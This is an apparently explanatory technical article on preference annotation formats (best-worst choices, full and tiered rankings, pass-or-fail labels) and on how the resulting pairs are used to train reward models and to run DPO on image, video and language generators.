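| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 45 |
| 20 | 28 | 37 | 62 | 190 |

Finding the best and worst outputs takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all, but it also settles fewer pairs. For five or more outputs, the full ranking settles more pairs per comparison because the judge can reason from earlier answers. If B beats C and C beats D, the judge doesn't need to compare B with D. The full ranking settles 1.5 pairs per comparison against 1.3 for six outputs, and 3.1 against 1.3 for twenty.

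In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), a sorting algorithm chose which two medical images annotators compared next. They needed 209 comparisons on average to rank 50 images, instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. They agreed with each other no less than when they compared every pair, and they spent longer on each comparison. The researchers suspect that annotators rushed through the full set because they knew how much work lay ahead, but the difference could also arise because sorting skips many easy comparisons.

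If an annotator makes no mistakes, a full ranking gives the developer the most pairwise comparisons for the effort. Best-worst choices make more sense if real annotators make many mistakes when ranking the middle outputs, or if the developer doesn't need those outputs ranked.

### Why the middle is harder

Ranking outputs fully requires comparing each one directly with its neighbours in the order, because there is no third output between two neighbours from which to infer their order. Six outputs have five pairs of neighbours. Finding the best and worst requires only two of these comparisons, the best with the second best and the worst with the second worst.

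Items in the middle of a ranking are usually the closest in quality. If latent scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the best and second-best of six pictures is on average about 1.5 times the gap between the third and fourth. With twenty pictures, the gap at the top is 3.7 times the gap between the tenth and eleventh. If the scores were spread evenly, pictures in the middle would be no closer together than those at the ends.

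People presumably make more mistakes when two outputs are close. Drawing on earlier experiments, Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026), in *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, build this assumption into a simulation of experts comparing several objects. In the most extreme version, the possible error when comparing neighbours in a ranking of seven objects is six times as large as when comparing the first and last. They leave the exact relationship between closeness and error to later research.

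### Ranking ten life values twice

The most direct comparison of the two formats is *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, which Garston Liang, Mackenzie Glover and Guy Hawkins published in September 2026. In three online experiments, people ordered ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power, by personal importance. People's values rarely change within minutes, so if the same person gives two different orders, the difference is probably error.

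In the first experiment, 101 people ranked the ten values twice by dragging them into an ordered list. In the second, 100 other people completed a best-worst task twice. The task used 11 sets of five or six values, and across the sets each value appeared six times and each pair three times. The researchers then ordered the values by their count scores. In the third, 148 people completed both the ranking and best-worst tasks in random order. In each experiment, some participants saw different descriptions of the values the second time, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" instead of "benevolence".

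The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order both times minus the share in the opposite order, with an adjustment for ties:

| Tasks | Same descriptions | Different descriptions | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking twice | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Best-worst choices twice | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The best-worst task was clearly more consistent than full ranking. When people ranked the values twice, a different value took first place 54% of the time and last place 62% of the time. Changes were more common towards the middle, with a peak of 81% at sixth place. If the second ranking had been random, each place would have changed 90% of the time.

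However, the best-worst task collected much more data. Each person made 22 picks, which imply 87 pairwise comparisons, while one ranking of ten values implies 45. The best-worst experiment also took longer, at 8.6 minutes on average compared with 4.6. If each person had ranked the values twice on each occasion and the researchers had averaged the results, we estimate that tau would have risen from 0.55 to about 0.66 for people who saw the same descriptions. This assumes that errors are independent and roughly normal. The extra data therefore explain perhaps two-fifths of the gap between 0.55 and 0.82.

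The design may also have favoured the best-worst task because the order of the values within each best-worst set never changed, while the ranking task started from a randomly ordered list. Someone who tends to click near the top of a list would make the same mistakes in both best-worst sessions and so look consistent. Best-worst scores also allow ties (each person's ten values had only about seven different scores), whereas the ranking forced people to separate values they may have considered equal.

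The third experiment suggests that rankings can be more reliable than the first experiment implies. For the same descriptions, people's rankings in the third experiment agreed more closely with their best-worst scores (0.75) than rankings in the first experiment agreed with a second ranking (0.55). Best-worst scores contain less error than a second ranking, but under the same assumptions as before, that should have raised the agreement only to about 0.65. People in the third experiment may have ranked more carefully than those in the first.

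Averaged over everyone, the two methods gave almost the same order. The top five values and the bottom two were identical, and only tradition and hedonism swapped places. As with ratings of faces, best-worst choices mattered more for individual people than for group averages. But Liang and colleagues mention a 2013 study of beef labels by Lagerkvist in which the two methods disagreed. *Are ranking preferences information methods comparable with the choice experiment information* compared several formats in a consumer survey and found similar estimates of what people would pay but different weights for individual product features.

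These experiments also measured preferences rather than judgements of AI outputs. Rankings for faithfulness may be more stable than rankings of life values, because annotators can count errors. But the participants compared only ten short phrases, and an annotator comparing ten long answers would have much more to keep in mind.

### Whether the middle is mostly noise

People must have reproduced part of their middle order, despite the changes at sixth place. Those changes don't show that the middle order is almost random, because a value that slips from sixth to seventh counts the same as one that falls to tenth. If everyone had kept their first and last values and shuffled the other eight, tau would average 17/45, or about 0.38, because the two fixed values settle 17 of the 45 pairs. The actual figure was 0.47, even though people changed their first and last values more than half of the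 time.

Best-worst count scores exaggerate the gaps at the top and bottom of a ranking. Someone who never makes mistakes picks their favourite value as best in all six of its sets, which gives it a score of 1. They pick their second favourite as best only in the three of its sets that don't include the favourite, so it scores 0.5, however close the two values really are. This may explain some of the pattern in the third experiment, where the middle values seem closer together. Among people who saw the same descriptions, the scores of the values ranked first and second differed by 0.40, and those ranked ninth and tenth by 0.38, while other adjacent values differed by only 0.11 on average.

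Economists have long doubted the reliability of the lower places in a ranking. Since 1982, several studies have found that the estimated differences between options shrink as researchers include more of the lower places, as if people rank those more carelessly. This pattern puts the most noise at the bottom of the ranking, whereas the life values experiment found the most in the middle. If this pattern is correct, picking the worst option is not especially easy.

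Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, show that the same shrinkage can occur when people rank perfectly coherently. They gave three options latent scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and assumed that people's errors followed a uniform distribution. They then calculated what the usual logit model, which assumes Gumbel errors, would estimate. The estimates for the first two scores were 2.21 and 1.27 from the best picks alone, but 1.85 and 0.88 from the full rankings. Every place in the rankings came from the same scores and errors, so the shrinkage was due entirely to the model's wrong assumption about the errors.

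Some people struggle to rank, though. *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (2012) points out that full rankings make estimates more precise but can bias them substantially if some respondents can't do the task. Its solution is to estimate people's ranking ability and preferences together. A simpler option for AI outputs is to let annotators stop once they can no longer see a difference.

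### After reading everything

The strongest reason to ask for a full ranking is that most of the annotator's time goes to reading, which both methods require. Six answers of 500 words each take about 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If each comparison from memory then takes ten seconds, finding the best and worst answers adds 70 seconds, while ranking all six adds 100. The full ranking takes about 4% longer in total and gives the order of all 15 pairs instead of nine.

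If the annotator has to reread two of the answers to order the middle ones, the ranking takes another four minutes. It then takes about a third longer than marking only the best and worst, but it still gives the order of two-thirds more pairs. When the items are six single words, reading takes almost no time, so the extra comparisons make up a larger share of the work.

Ranking also requires much less viewing than judging every pair. In *WorldJen*, judging every pair means watching each of the six clips five times. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes, fewer than four per pair on average. They couldn't declare a tie, so they had to choose "Slightly better" even if two clips seemed equally good.

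*Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons, which the researchers consider more reliable than ranking a whole series at once. Ten trained annotators compared each pair of images in a series and could mark two as indistinguishable. The researchers used the answers to remove images that annotators couldn't tell apart and series with conflicting comparisons. A single ranking can't contain a cycle, so an annotator's inconsistencies remain hidden unless someone repeats the set.

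A language model needs very little extra computation to rank a whole group of texts instead of picking only the best and worst, because it has to process the same texts either way. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) counts comparing two texts and ranking a small group as one request each. This slightly understates the computation needed for ranking, because the model has to process more text in a longer request.

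### Rankings that allow ties

When a ranking allows ties, annotators don't have to invent an order for outputs that look equally good. *ImageReward* collected its training data this way in 2023. Annotators saw four to nine images per prompt. They first graded each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and marked problems such as malformed bodies. Then they dragged the images into five slots, from best to worst. Each slot could hold at most two images, which kept annotators from calling everything average. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier grades.

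The project collected 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, or about 15 per prompt. Picking only the best and worst of six or seven images would have given nine or eleven pairs, respectively. Since the annotators had already graded every image, sorting them probably took little extra time. But two annotators agreed on only 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This average includes easy and difficult pairs, so it doesn't show how reliable the additional pairs were, which compared images that were neither best nor worst.

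The limit of two images per slot could also force annotators to rank images differently when they looked equally good. Annotators had to put two of the nine images in each of four slots and one in the fifth, so three images could never share a slot. *EditScore* avoided this by letting annotators put any number of its five edited images in the same tier.

In the tiered ranking 1|234|5, image 1 beats the other four, and images 2, 3 and 4 each beat image 5, which gives seven pairwise comparisons. Picking image 1 as best and image 5 as worst gives the same seven, but doesn't show that the middle three are equal.

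A best-worst choice works less well if the true order is 3|12|45, where images 4 and 5 tie for worst. The annotator has to mark one of them as worst, and marking 5 falsely implies that 4 is better. The choice also doesn't show that images 1 and 2 are both better than 4. The tiers give eight correct pairs, while the best-worst choice gives six correct pairs and one false one.

EditScore had two experts discuss each set of images until they agreed on a ranking. To test this method, the researchers had four experts working alone and four pairs of experts rank the same sample. By the strictest measure of agreement, the experts working alone gave the same ranking in 90% of cases for following the prompt, 83% for consistency and 79% for overall quality. The pairs did so in 93%, 95% and 90% of cases. The researchers think discussion helped most with consistency because one person can easily miss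 a small change in the background.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the middle is mostly noise. If experts had ordered the middle three of five images at random, two experts would have given the same strict ranking at most one time in six. But the images came from 11 models, some much weaker than others, and experts could tie images that were too close to separate. Ranking six images from one capable model would be a harder test of whether experts agree.

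### Choosing between the formats

Marking the best and worst of three outputs gives a full ranking. With four, a developer can complete the ranking by asking which of the two unmarked outputs is better. With five to about eight, the choice of format depends mainly on how long the outputs take to read. If annotators spend ten minutes reading them, they should probably sort them into tiers. If the outputs are single words or short phrases, the time that sorting takes may be better spent on more sets of four. With twenty outputs, a full ranking takes more than twice as many comparisons as finding the best and worst, and many of those comparisons are between nearly equal outputs.

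The choice of format also depends on the purpose. To choose one bicycle picture for a poster, a developer needs only the best pick. ImageReward also chose formats by purpose, collecting training data with rankings but asking only for the best and worst images when testing automatic scorers. A developer who wants to know which picture is third needs either a ranking or overlapping sets. Comparing image models doesn't require a full ranking for each prompt, because best and worst picks from many prompts can put the models in order.

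Overlapping sets are also better for measuring the distances between items from one person's answers, because a single ranking contains only the order. Orme, whose company sells best-worst software, tested this with 350 people who had just seen the populations of nine European countries. They judged seven sets of four countries by population. The average scores put France and the United Kingdom, which have about 65 million people each, close together, with Germany clearly above them and Spain clearly below. Rankings could show the same thing only if they came from many people, since some would put France ahead and others the United Kingdom.

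A developer who is unsure whether the middle outputs are worth ordering can have annotators rank about 100 sets twice, some days apart, and check how often the middle pairs keep their order. If the annotators' mistakes on the two occasions are independent, the earlier calculation for two annotators applies, so they order a pair correctly 60% of the time if it keeps its order only 52% of the time. At 60% accuracy, six independent middle pairs contain about a third as many bits of information as a single pair at 90%. At 75% accuracy, where pairs keep their order about 63% of the time, the six contain as much information as two pairs at 90%, which is easily worth spending 30 seconds to order them after a long read.

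## Using best and worst outputs as training pairs

Each best-worst choice gives a preference pair, in which the picture marked best is the preferred output and the picture marked worst is the rejected one. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model or to train the image generator directly, without scoring the whole pool of outputs.

### From a choice to a loss

A reward model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a number r. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for each pair is

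−log σ(r_best − r_worst)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward as the latent score. The difference is that the reward model calculates the score from the picture, so it can also score pictures that nobody has judged.

Suppose the model gives the best bicycle picture a reward of 1.5 and the worst 0.5. The loss is 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, it would be 1.31. The strength of the correction is 1 − σ(r_best − r_worst), which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Once the model scores the best picture four points above the worst, the strength falls to 0.02 and the pair barely changes the model. If a pair is mislabeled, its correction is in the wrong direction and gets stronger as the model improves.

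In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the generator starts as a copy of a frozen reference model, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ(β log[p(best)/p_ref(best)] − β log[p(worst)/p_ref(worst)])

Here p is the probability that the generator produces an output, and p_ref is the same probability for the reference model. Training reduces the loss by making the best output more likely, relative to the reference model, than the worst. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

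Image generators that work by removing noise don't provide these probabilities in a usable form. Developers therefore add noise to both pictures and measure how well the model predicts the way back to the clean picture. A smaller prediction error E stands in for a higher probability. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the loss is

−log σ(−β[(E_best − E_worst) − (E_ref,best − E_ref,worst)])

This formula depends only on differences in error, so the loss can fall even when the generator gets worse at producing both pictures. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 for both. If training moves the generator's errors to 0.18 for the best picture and 0.21 for the worst, the loss falls. It falls further if the errors move to 0.22 and 0.27, although both are then higher than the reference model's. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where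 the probabilities of both answers can drop, and links it to nearly identical pairs.

### Two ways to collect the pairs

The Qwen-Image developers generated several images for each prompt using different random seeds, which set the starting noise that a generator turns into a picture. Some prompts had a reference image showing a good result. Annotators marked a best and a worst image, or rejected the whole set, only for prompts without a reference image.

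The option to reject the set matters because DPO makes the preferred image more likely even if it is only the least bad of six. *OSPO* (2025) automates the same check by scoring each image on questions about the prompt and dropping a pair if the preferred image scores below 0.6. It also drops the pair if the rejected image passes every question, since nothing is then wrong with that image.

When a reference image existed, annotators first compared the generated images with it. If they saw a large discrepancy, they marked only the worst generated image, as the rejected output, because the training formula accepts the reference image as the preferred output. The reference image can be better than anything the generator produced, but it may also differ from the rejected image in style, and the generator could learn the style rather than the correction.

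The developers used DPO for most of this training and then refined the image model with a reward model. The image model's score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions. That gain covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much the best-worst pairs contributed.

*LongCat-Image Technical Report* also describes training with DPO, but with pairs built from grades, where outputs graded 4 or 5 were preferred and those graded 1 or 2 were rejected. Suppose the six bicycles get 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each of the three pictures graded 4 or 5 with each of the two graded 1 or 2 gives six pairs, while a best-worst choice gives only the pair of 5 and 1. If the grades are 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4, grading gives no pairs, but an annotator making a best-worst choice might still mark a worst picture that has little wrong with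 it.

Dropping the 3s also protects against labeling errors, because an annotator has to misjudge a picture by at least two grades to label a bad one as good. Annotators can still disagree about the boundaries between grades, as with any absolute score, but most of these disagreements remove a pair instead of reversing it. The LongCat developers also tried skipping pairs that produced suspicious corrections during training, which makes sense because a wrong label can have a strong effect on the model.

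### Why extremes give clearer labels

If the quality of a generator's pictures follows a normal distribution, two random pictures for the same prompt differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of six differ by 2.53.

Annotators' judgements contain random error, though. Suppose this error is as large as the real differences between pictures, so that it makes up half of the variance in perceived quality. The picture they pick as best then tends to be one they overrated, and the one they pick as worst tends to be one they underrated. On average, only half of the perceived gap between the two is real. For the best and worst of six pictures, the average perceived gap is 2.53 × √2 ≈ 3.58, so the average true gap is about 1.79.

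The same assumptions give the share of pairs in which the supposedly best picture is really the worse of the two:

| Pictures in the set | True gap without errors | True gap with errors | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 11% |
| 6 | 2.53 | 1.79 | 6% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 2.01 | 4% |
| 20 | 3.74 | 2.64 | 1% |

With six pictures, the annotator's errors shrink the true gap between the pictures marked best and worst by almost a third, but it is still wider than the gap between two random pictures judged perfectly. Going from two pictures to six removes three-quarters of the wrong labels, while going from eight to twenty removes only a few more and takes much more looking.

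An annotator could instead judge the same six pictures as three separate pairs. This gives three labels, each wrong a quarter of the time, which together contain about 0.57 bits of information. The single best-worst pair contains about 0.67 bits, slightly more for the same amount of looking, even though the developer discards everything else the choice implies.

### What wide gaps leave out

Best-worst pairs have clear labels because the two outputs usually differ widely in quality. If annotators make no errors, about 2% of best-worst pairs from sets of six are less than one standard deviation apart in quality, compared with 52% of random pairs. A reward model trained on best-worst pairs therefore gets very few examples of outputs that are close in quality. It may learn to detect melted wheels and missing signs, which is enough to order nearly every training pair, without learning to tell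 a sign that reads OPEN from one that reads OPNE.

Developers then use the reward model to compare outputs of similar quality. In Qwen-Image's second stage of training, a reward model scores a group of images for the same prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six good images of a bicycle get rewards between 1.0 and 1.1, this rescaling makes their differences count as much as those between excellent and terrible images. Any error in ranking the six therefore affects training as much as it would if the reward gaps were large.

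Reward models do struggle with tests where the answers differ only subtly. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that RewardBench, one of the first dedicated tests of reward models, rarely exposes a failure to notice small differences in content. A newer test, RM-Bench, exposes this failure by inserting errors into answers and restyling weaker answers to look more polished. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on answers that differed only in style, where the right choice depended on the preference in the prompt. The best model ordered 70% of pairs correctly and picked the best of four answers 49% of the time. But *RMGAP* didn't vary the training data, so wide gaps between the answers in training pairs may not be the cause. Either way, accuracy measured on best-worst pairs, as it may have been for *HPSv3++*, wouldn't reveal the problem.

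Developers can use the unmarked pictures to make pairs with smaller gaps in quality. The best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations better than an unmarked picture, half its average lead over the worst. Pairing the best with each of the four unmarked pictures gives four more pairs without any new annotation. These pairs are also among those that cause no bias when developers split a best-worst choice into pairs under the Plackett–Luce model.

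### Experiments with different pairs

Developers disagree about how far apart in quality the two outputs in a pair should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that some papers favor strong contrasts and others favor minimal differences. Most experiments on this question use a reward model instead of annotators because it can score hundreds of outputs, which lets researchers choose any pair.

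For images, the evidence favours training on pairs with very different scores over pairs with similar ones. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward. They then trained a generator with DPO on the pair with the widest score gap, the pair with the narrowest gap, or all six pairs. Training on the widest gaps improved the generator fastest and most, training on the narrowest gaps improved it least, and training on all six pairs fell in between.

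Their explanation is that DPO treats every pair alike. If four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, the first clearly beats the second, while the difference between the last two is probably noise, but the loss gives both pairs the same target. The experiment can't show whether the narrow pairs did badly because ImageReward had ordered many of them wrongly or because similar images offer little to learn from. Both problems would be present with human annotators.

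*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) compared training pairs selected by a reward model with pairs labeled by people. For each of 58,000 prompts, a reward model called PickScore selected the best and worst of 16 new images. A generator trained on these pairs scored higher on PickScore and on VILA, an aesthetic measure, than one trained on people's choices for the same prompts, but lower on VQAscore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The gain on PickScore is partly circular because PickScore also selected the pairs. The images also differed between the two datasets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using the best and worst images.

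### A rejected output that isn't the worst

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) began with the usual procedure for language models, in which a reward model picks the best and worst of five answers. When they raised the number of answers to as many as 200, so that the best and worst were further apart, the trained models did not steadily improve, and some got worse.

The researchers then took seven answers from each group of 200: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven answers form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained four language models on each kind. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length.

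In most cases, the best pair was a chosen answer two standard deviations above the average and a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. Trained on such pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons, about three percentage points more than with the highest and lowest answers. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the average, the model won only 34.6%. The highest and lowest answers produced the smallest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers probably also fails in a way the model rarely does, so learning to avoid that failure helps little.

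If scores are normally distributed, the worst of six outputs lies on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.75 for the worst of 200, so best-worst annotation rarely selects outputs low enough to cause this problem. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random answers and choosing the best of as many as is practical. They call the worst of five a good stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, although under the same assumption it is only 1.16 below.

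The recommended rule made its largest gain over the procedure that had failed. After correction for length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 49.1% of comparisons with 400 answers under the new rule, and 42.0% when the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. But an earlier project had reached 48.2% with the best and worst of five answers, so generating 80 times as many raised the win rate by less than one percentage point. Without the length correction, the gain was 2.7 points.

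### The best pick matters more than the worst

The experiment by Xiao and colleagues changes the gap whenever it changes either answer. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the two. They took five answers per prompt from two collections, used a reward model to order them from best to worst, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on different pairs. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Afterwards it scored:

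| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Fourth | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Third | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Second | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Second | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Third | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Fourth | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Replacing the worst answer in the pair with the second best lowers the score by at most three points. Replacing the best answer with the fourth best lowers it by almost six points on one collection and eleven on the other. The best-worst pair scored highest on both, so these results give no sign that the worst of five answers is too extreme to use in a training pair.

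In a further test, Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected answers. Widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers this way added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the preferred answers at a roughly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best answer with the worst worked about as well as pairing it with a random one.

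Their theoretical explanation starts from the generator that minimises the DPO loss. If preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, its probability for an answer is proportional to

p_ref × (w/l)^(1/β)

where w is how often the answer occurs among the preferred outputs and l is how often it occurs among the rejected ones. An answer that never occurs as preferred has w = 0, so it makes no difference how often it occurs as rejected. Once the rejected answers are clearly different from the preferred ones, making them even worse changes the ratio only for answers the generator was going to avoid anyway.

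Including rejected answers in training can still help, though the gain varies by benchmark. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the best UltraFeedback answers, it scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 36.5 it scored when trained on pairs of best and worst answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model trained on pairs scored 62.2, compared with 57.1 for the one trained on the best answers alone.

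For a developer using DPO, this suggests telling annotators to take more care over the best pick than the worst, and using larger sets, because the best of six outputs is usually better than the best of three. This advice may not apply to reward models, which have to score bad outputs accurately as well as good ones. None of these experiments trained a reward model on different pairs.

### What the middle adds

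In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) measured how much a generator learns from outputs that a single pair would discard. Their method uses every image for a prompt and turns PickScore's scores into weights that add up to zero. Training then makes images with positive weights more likely and images with negative weights less likely. They compared three versions of the method, which used the full scores, only the order of the images, or only which image was best, with all the others treated as equal.

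On ImageReward's scale, the untrained generator averaged 0.17. Training with only the best image identified raised this to 0.78, and training with the full scores raised it to 0.81. Across all five automatic measures, identifying only the best image achieved 86% to 95% of the gain from the full scores. Training with only the rank order reached 0.58. This version spaced the images evenly, so a trivial difference between third and fourth place counted as much as a large one between first and second.

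The result for the full order is a reason for caution about paying for full rankings to train a generator this way. The middle outputs may still be useful, since the full scores beat the best pick on every measure, and Chen and colleagues also got better results from the scores of all four images than from the widest pair. But annotators who mark only the best and worst don't supply such scores, so a developer would need a reward model or overlapping sets to get them.

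Close pairs may also be more useful than results from plain DPO suggest. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* confirms that these pairs slow training and weaken the result, but argues that they remain informative if developers handle them differently from easy pairs instead of discarding them.

### When the candidates are alike

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, object to any comparison between videos for the same prompt. When two videos are about equally good, annotators have to choose arbitrarily, and those choices become training labels. Offering a tie option doesn't fully solve this, because annotators then disagree about how close in quality two videos must be to count as tied.

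The proposed alternative is to show annotators one video at a time and ask whether it passes or fails on one dimension, such as whether bodies keep their shape. Any video that passes then counts as better than any video that fails, even if the prompts differ. Five annotators tried both methods on a sample. They agreed on 77% of the pass-or-fail labels and 55% of the comparisons, but these percentages exaggerate the difference because chance agreement is about 55% for the labels and 30% for the comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for comparisons.

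The objection applies more strongly to pairs than to best-worst choices. An annotator with two similar videos has to compare them, while an annotator with six can leave the similar ones unmarked. If all six are alike, though, the annotator still has to choose between similar videos unless the task allows skipping the set. If a good generator's videos all pass, pass-or-fail labels give the reward model no contrast to learn from.

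Pairing videos across prompts didn't make the reward model noticeably better. On new videos from other generators, the model was 79.5% accurate at judging physical plausibility and deformed bodies after training on pairs from different prompts, and 79.2% accurate after training on pairs from the same prompt. For faithfulness to the prompt, the figures were 60.3% and 59.3%. Both sets of pairs came from the same pass-or-fail labels, so this comparison tests only the pairing, not how annotators judged the videos. Pairing across prompts does let developers use prompts for which they have only one video.

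Lian and colleagues also added ties to the training data. The usual loss trains the reward model to score good videos above bad ones, but it doesn't limit how far apart two good videos may score. A generator trained on those rewards can learn to produce whatever quirk scores highest. For pairs in which both videos pass, they used a loss that is smallest when the two rewards are equal. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but the generator trained with it scored 0.900 instead of 0.869 on a test of how realistic people look in its videos.

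They advise against treating two failed videos as tied, since one may be much worse than the other. The unmarked outputs in a best-worst choice can't count as ties for the same reason. Sets that annotators call indistinguishable are better candidates for ties because annotators have compared those outputs directly. *HPSv3++* discarded such sets, but a developer could use them as ties to give the reward model some of the close comparisons that best-worst pairs lack.
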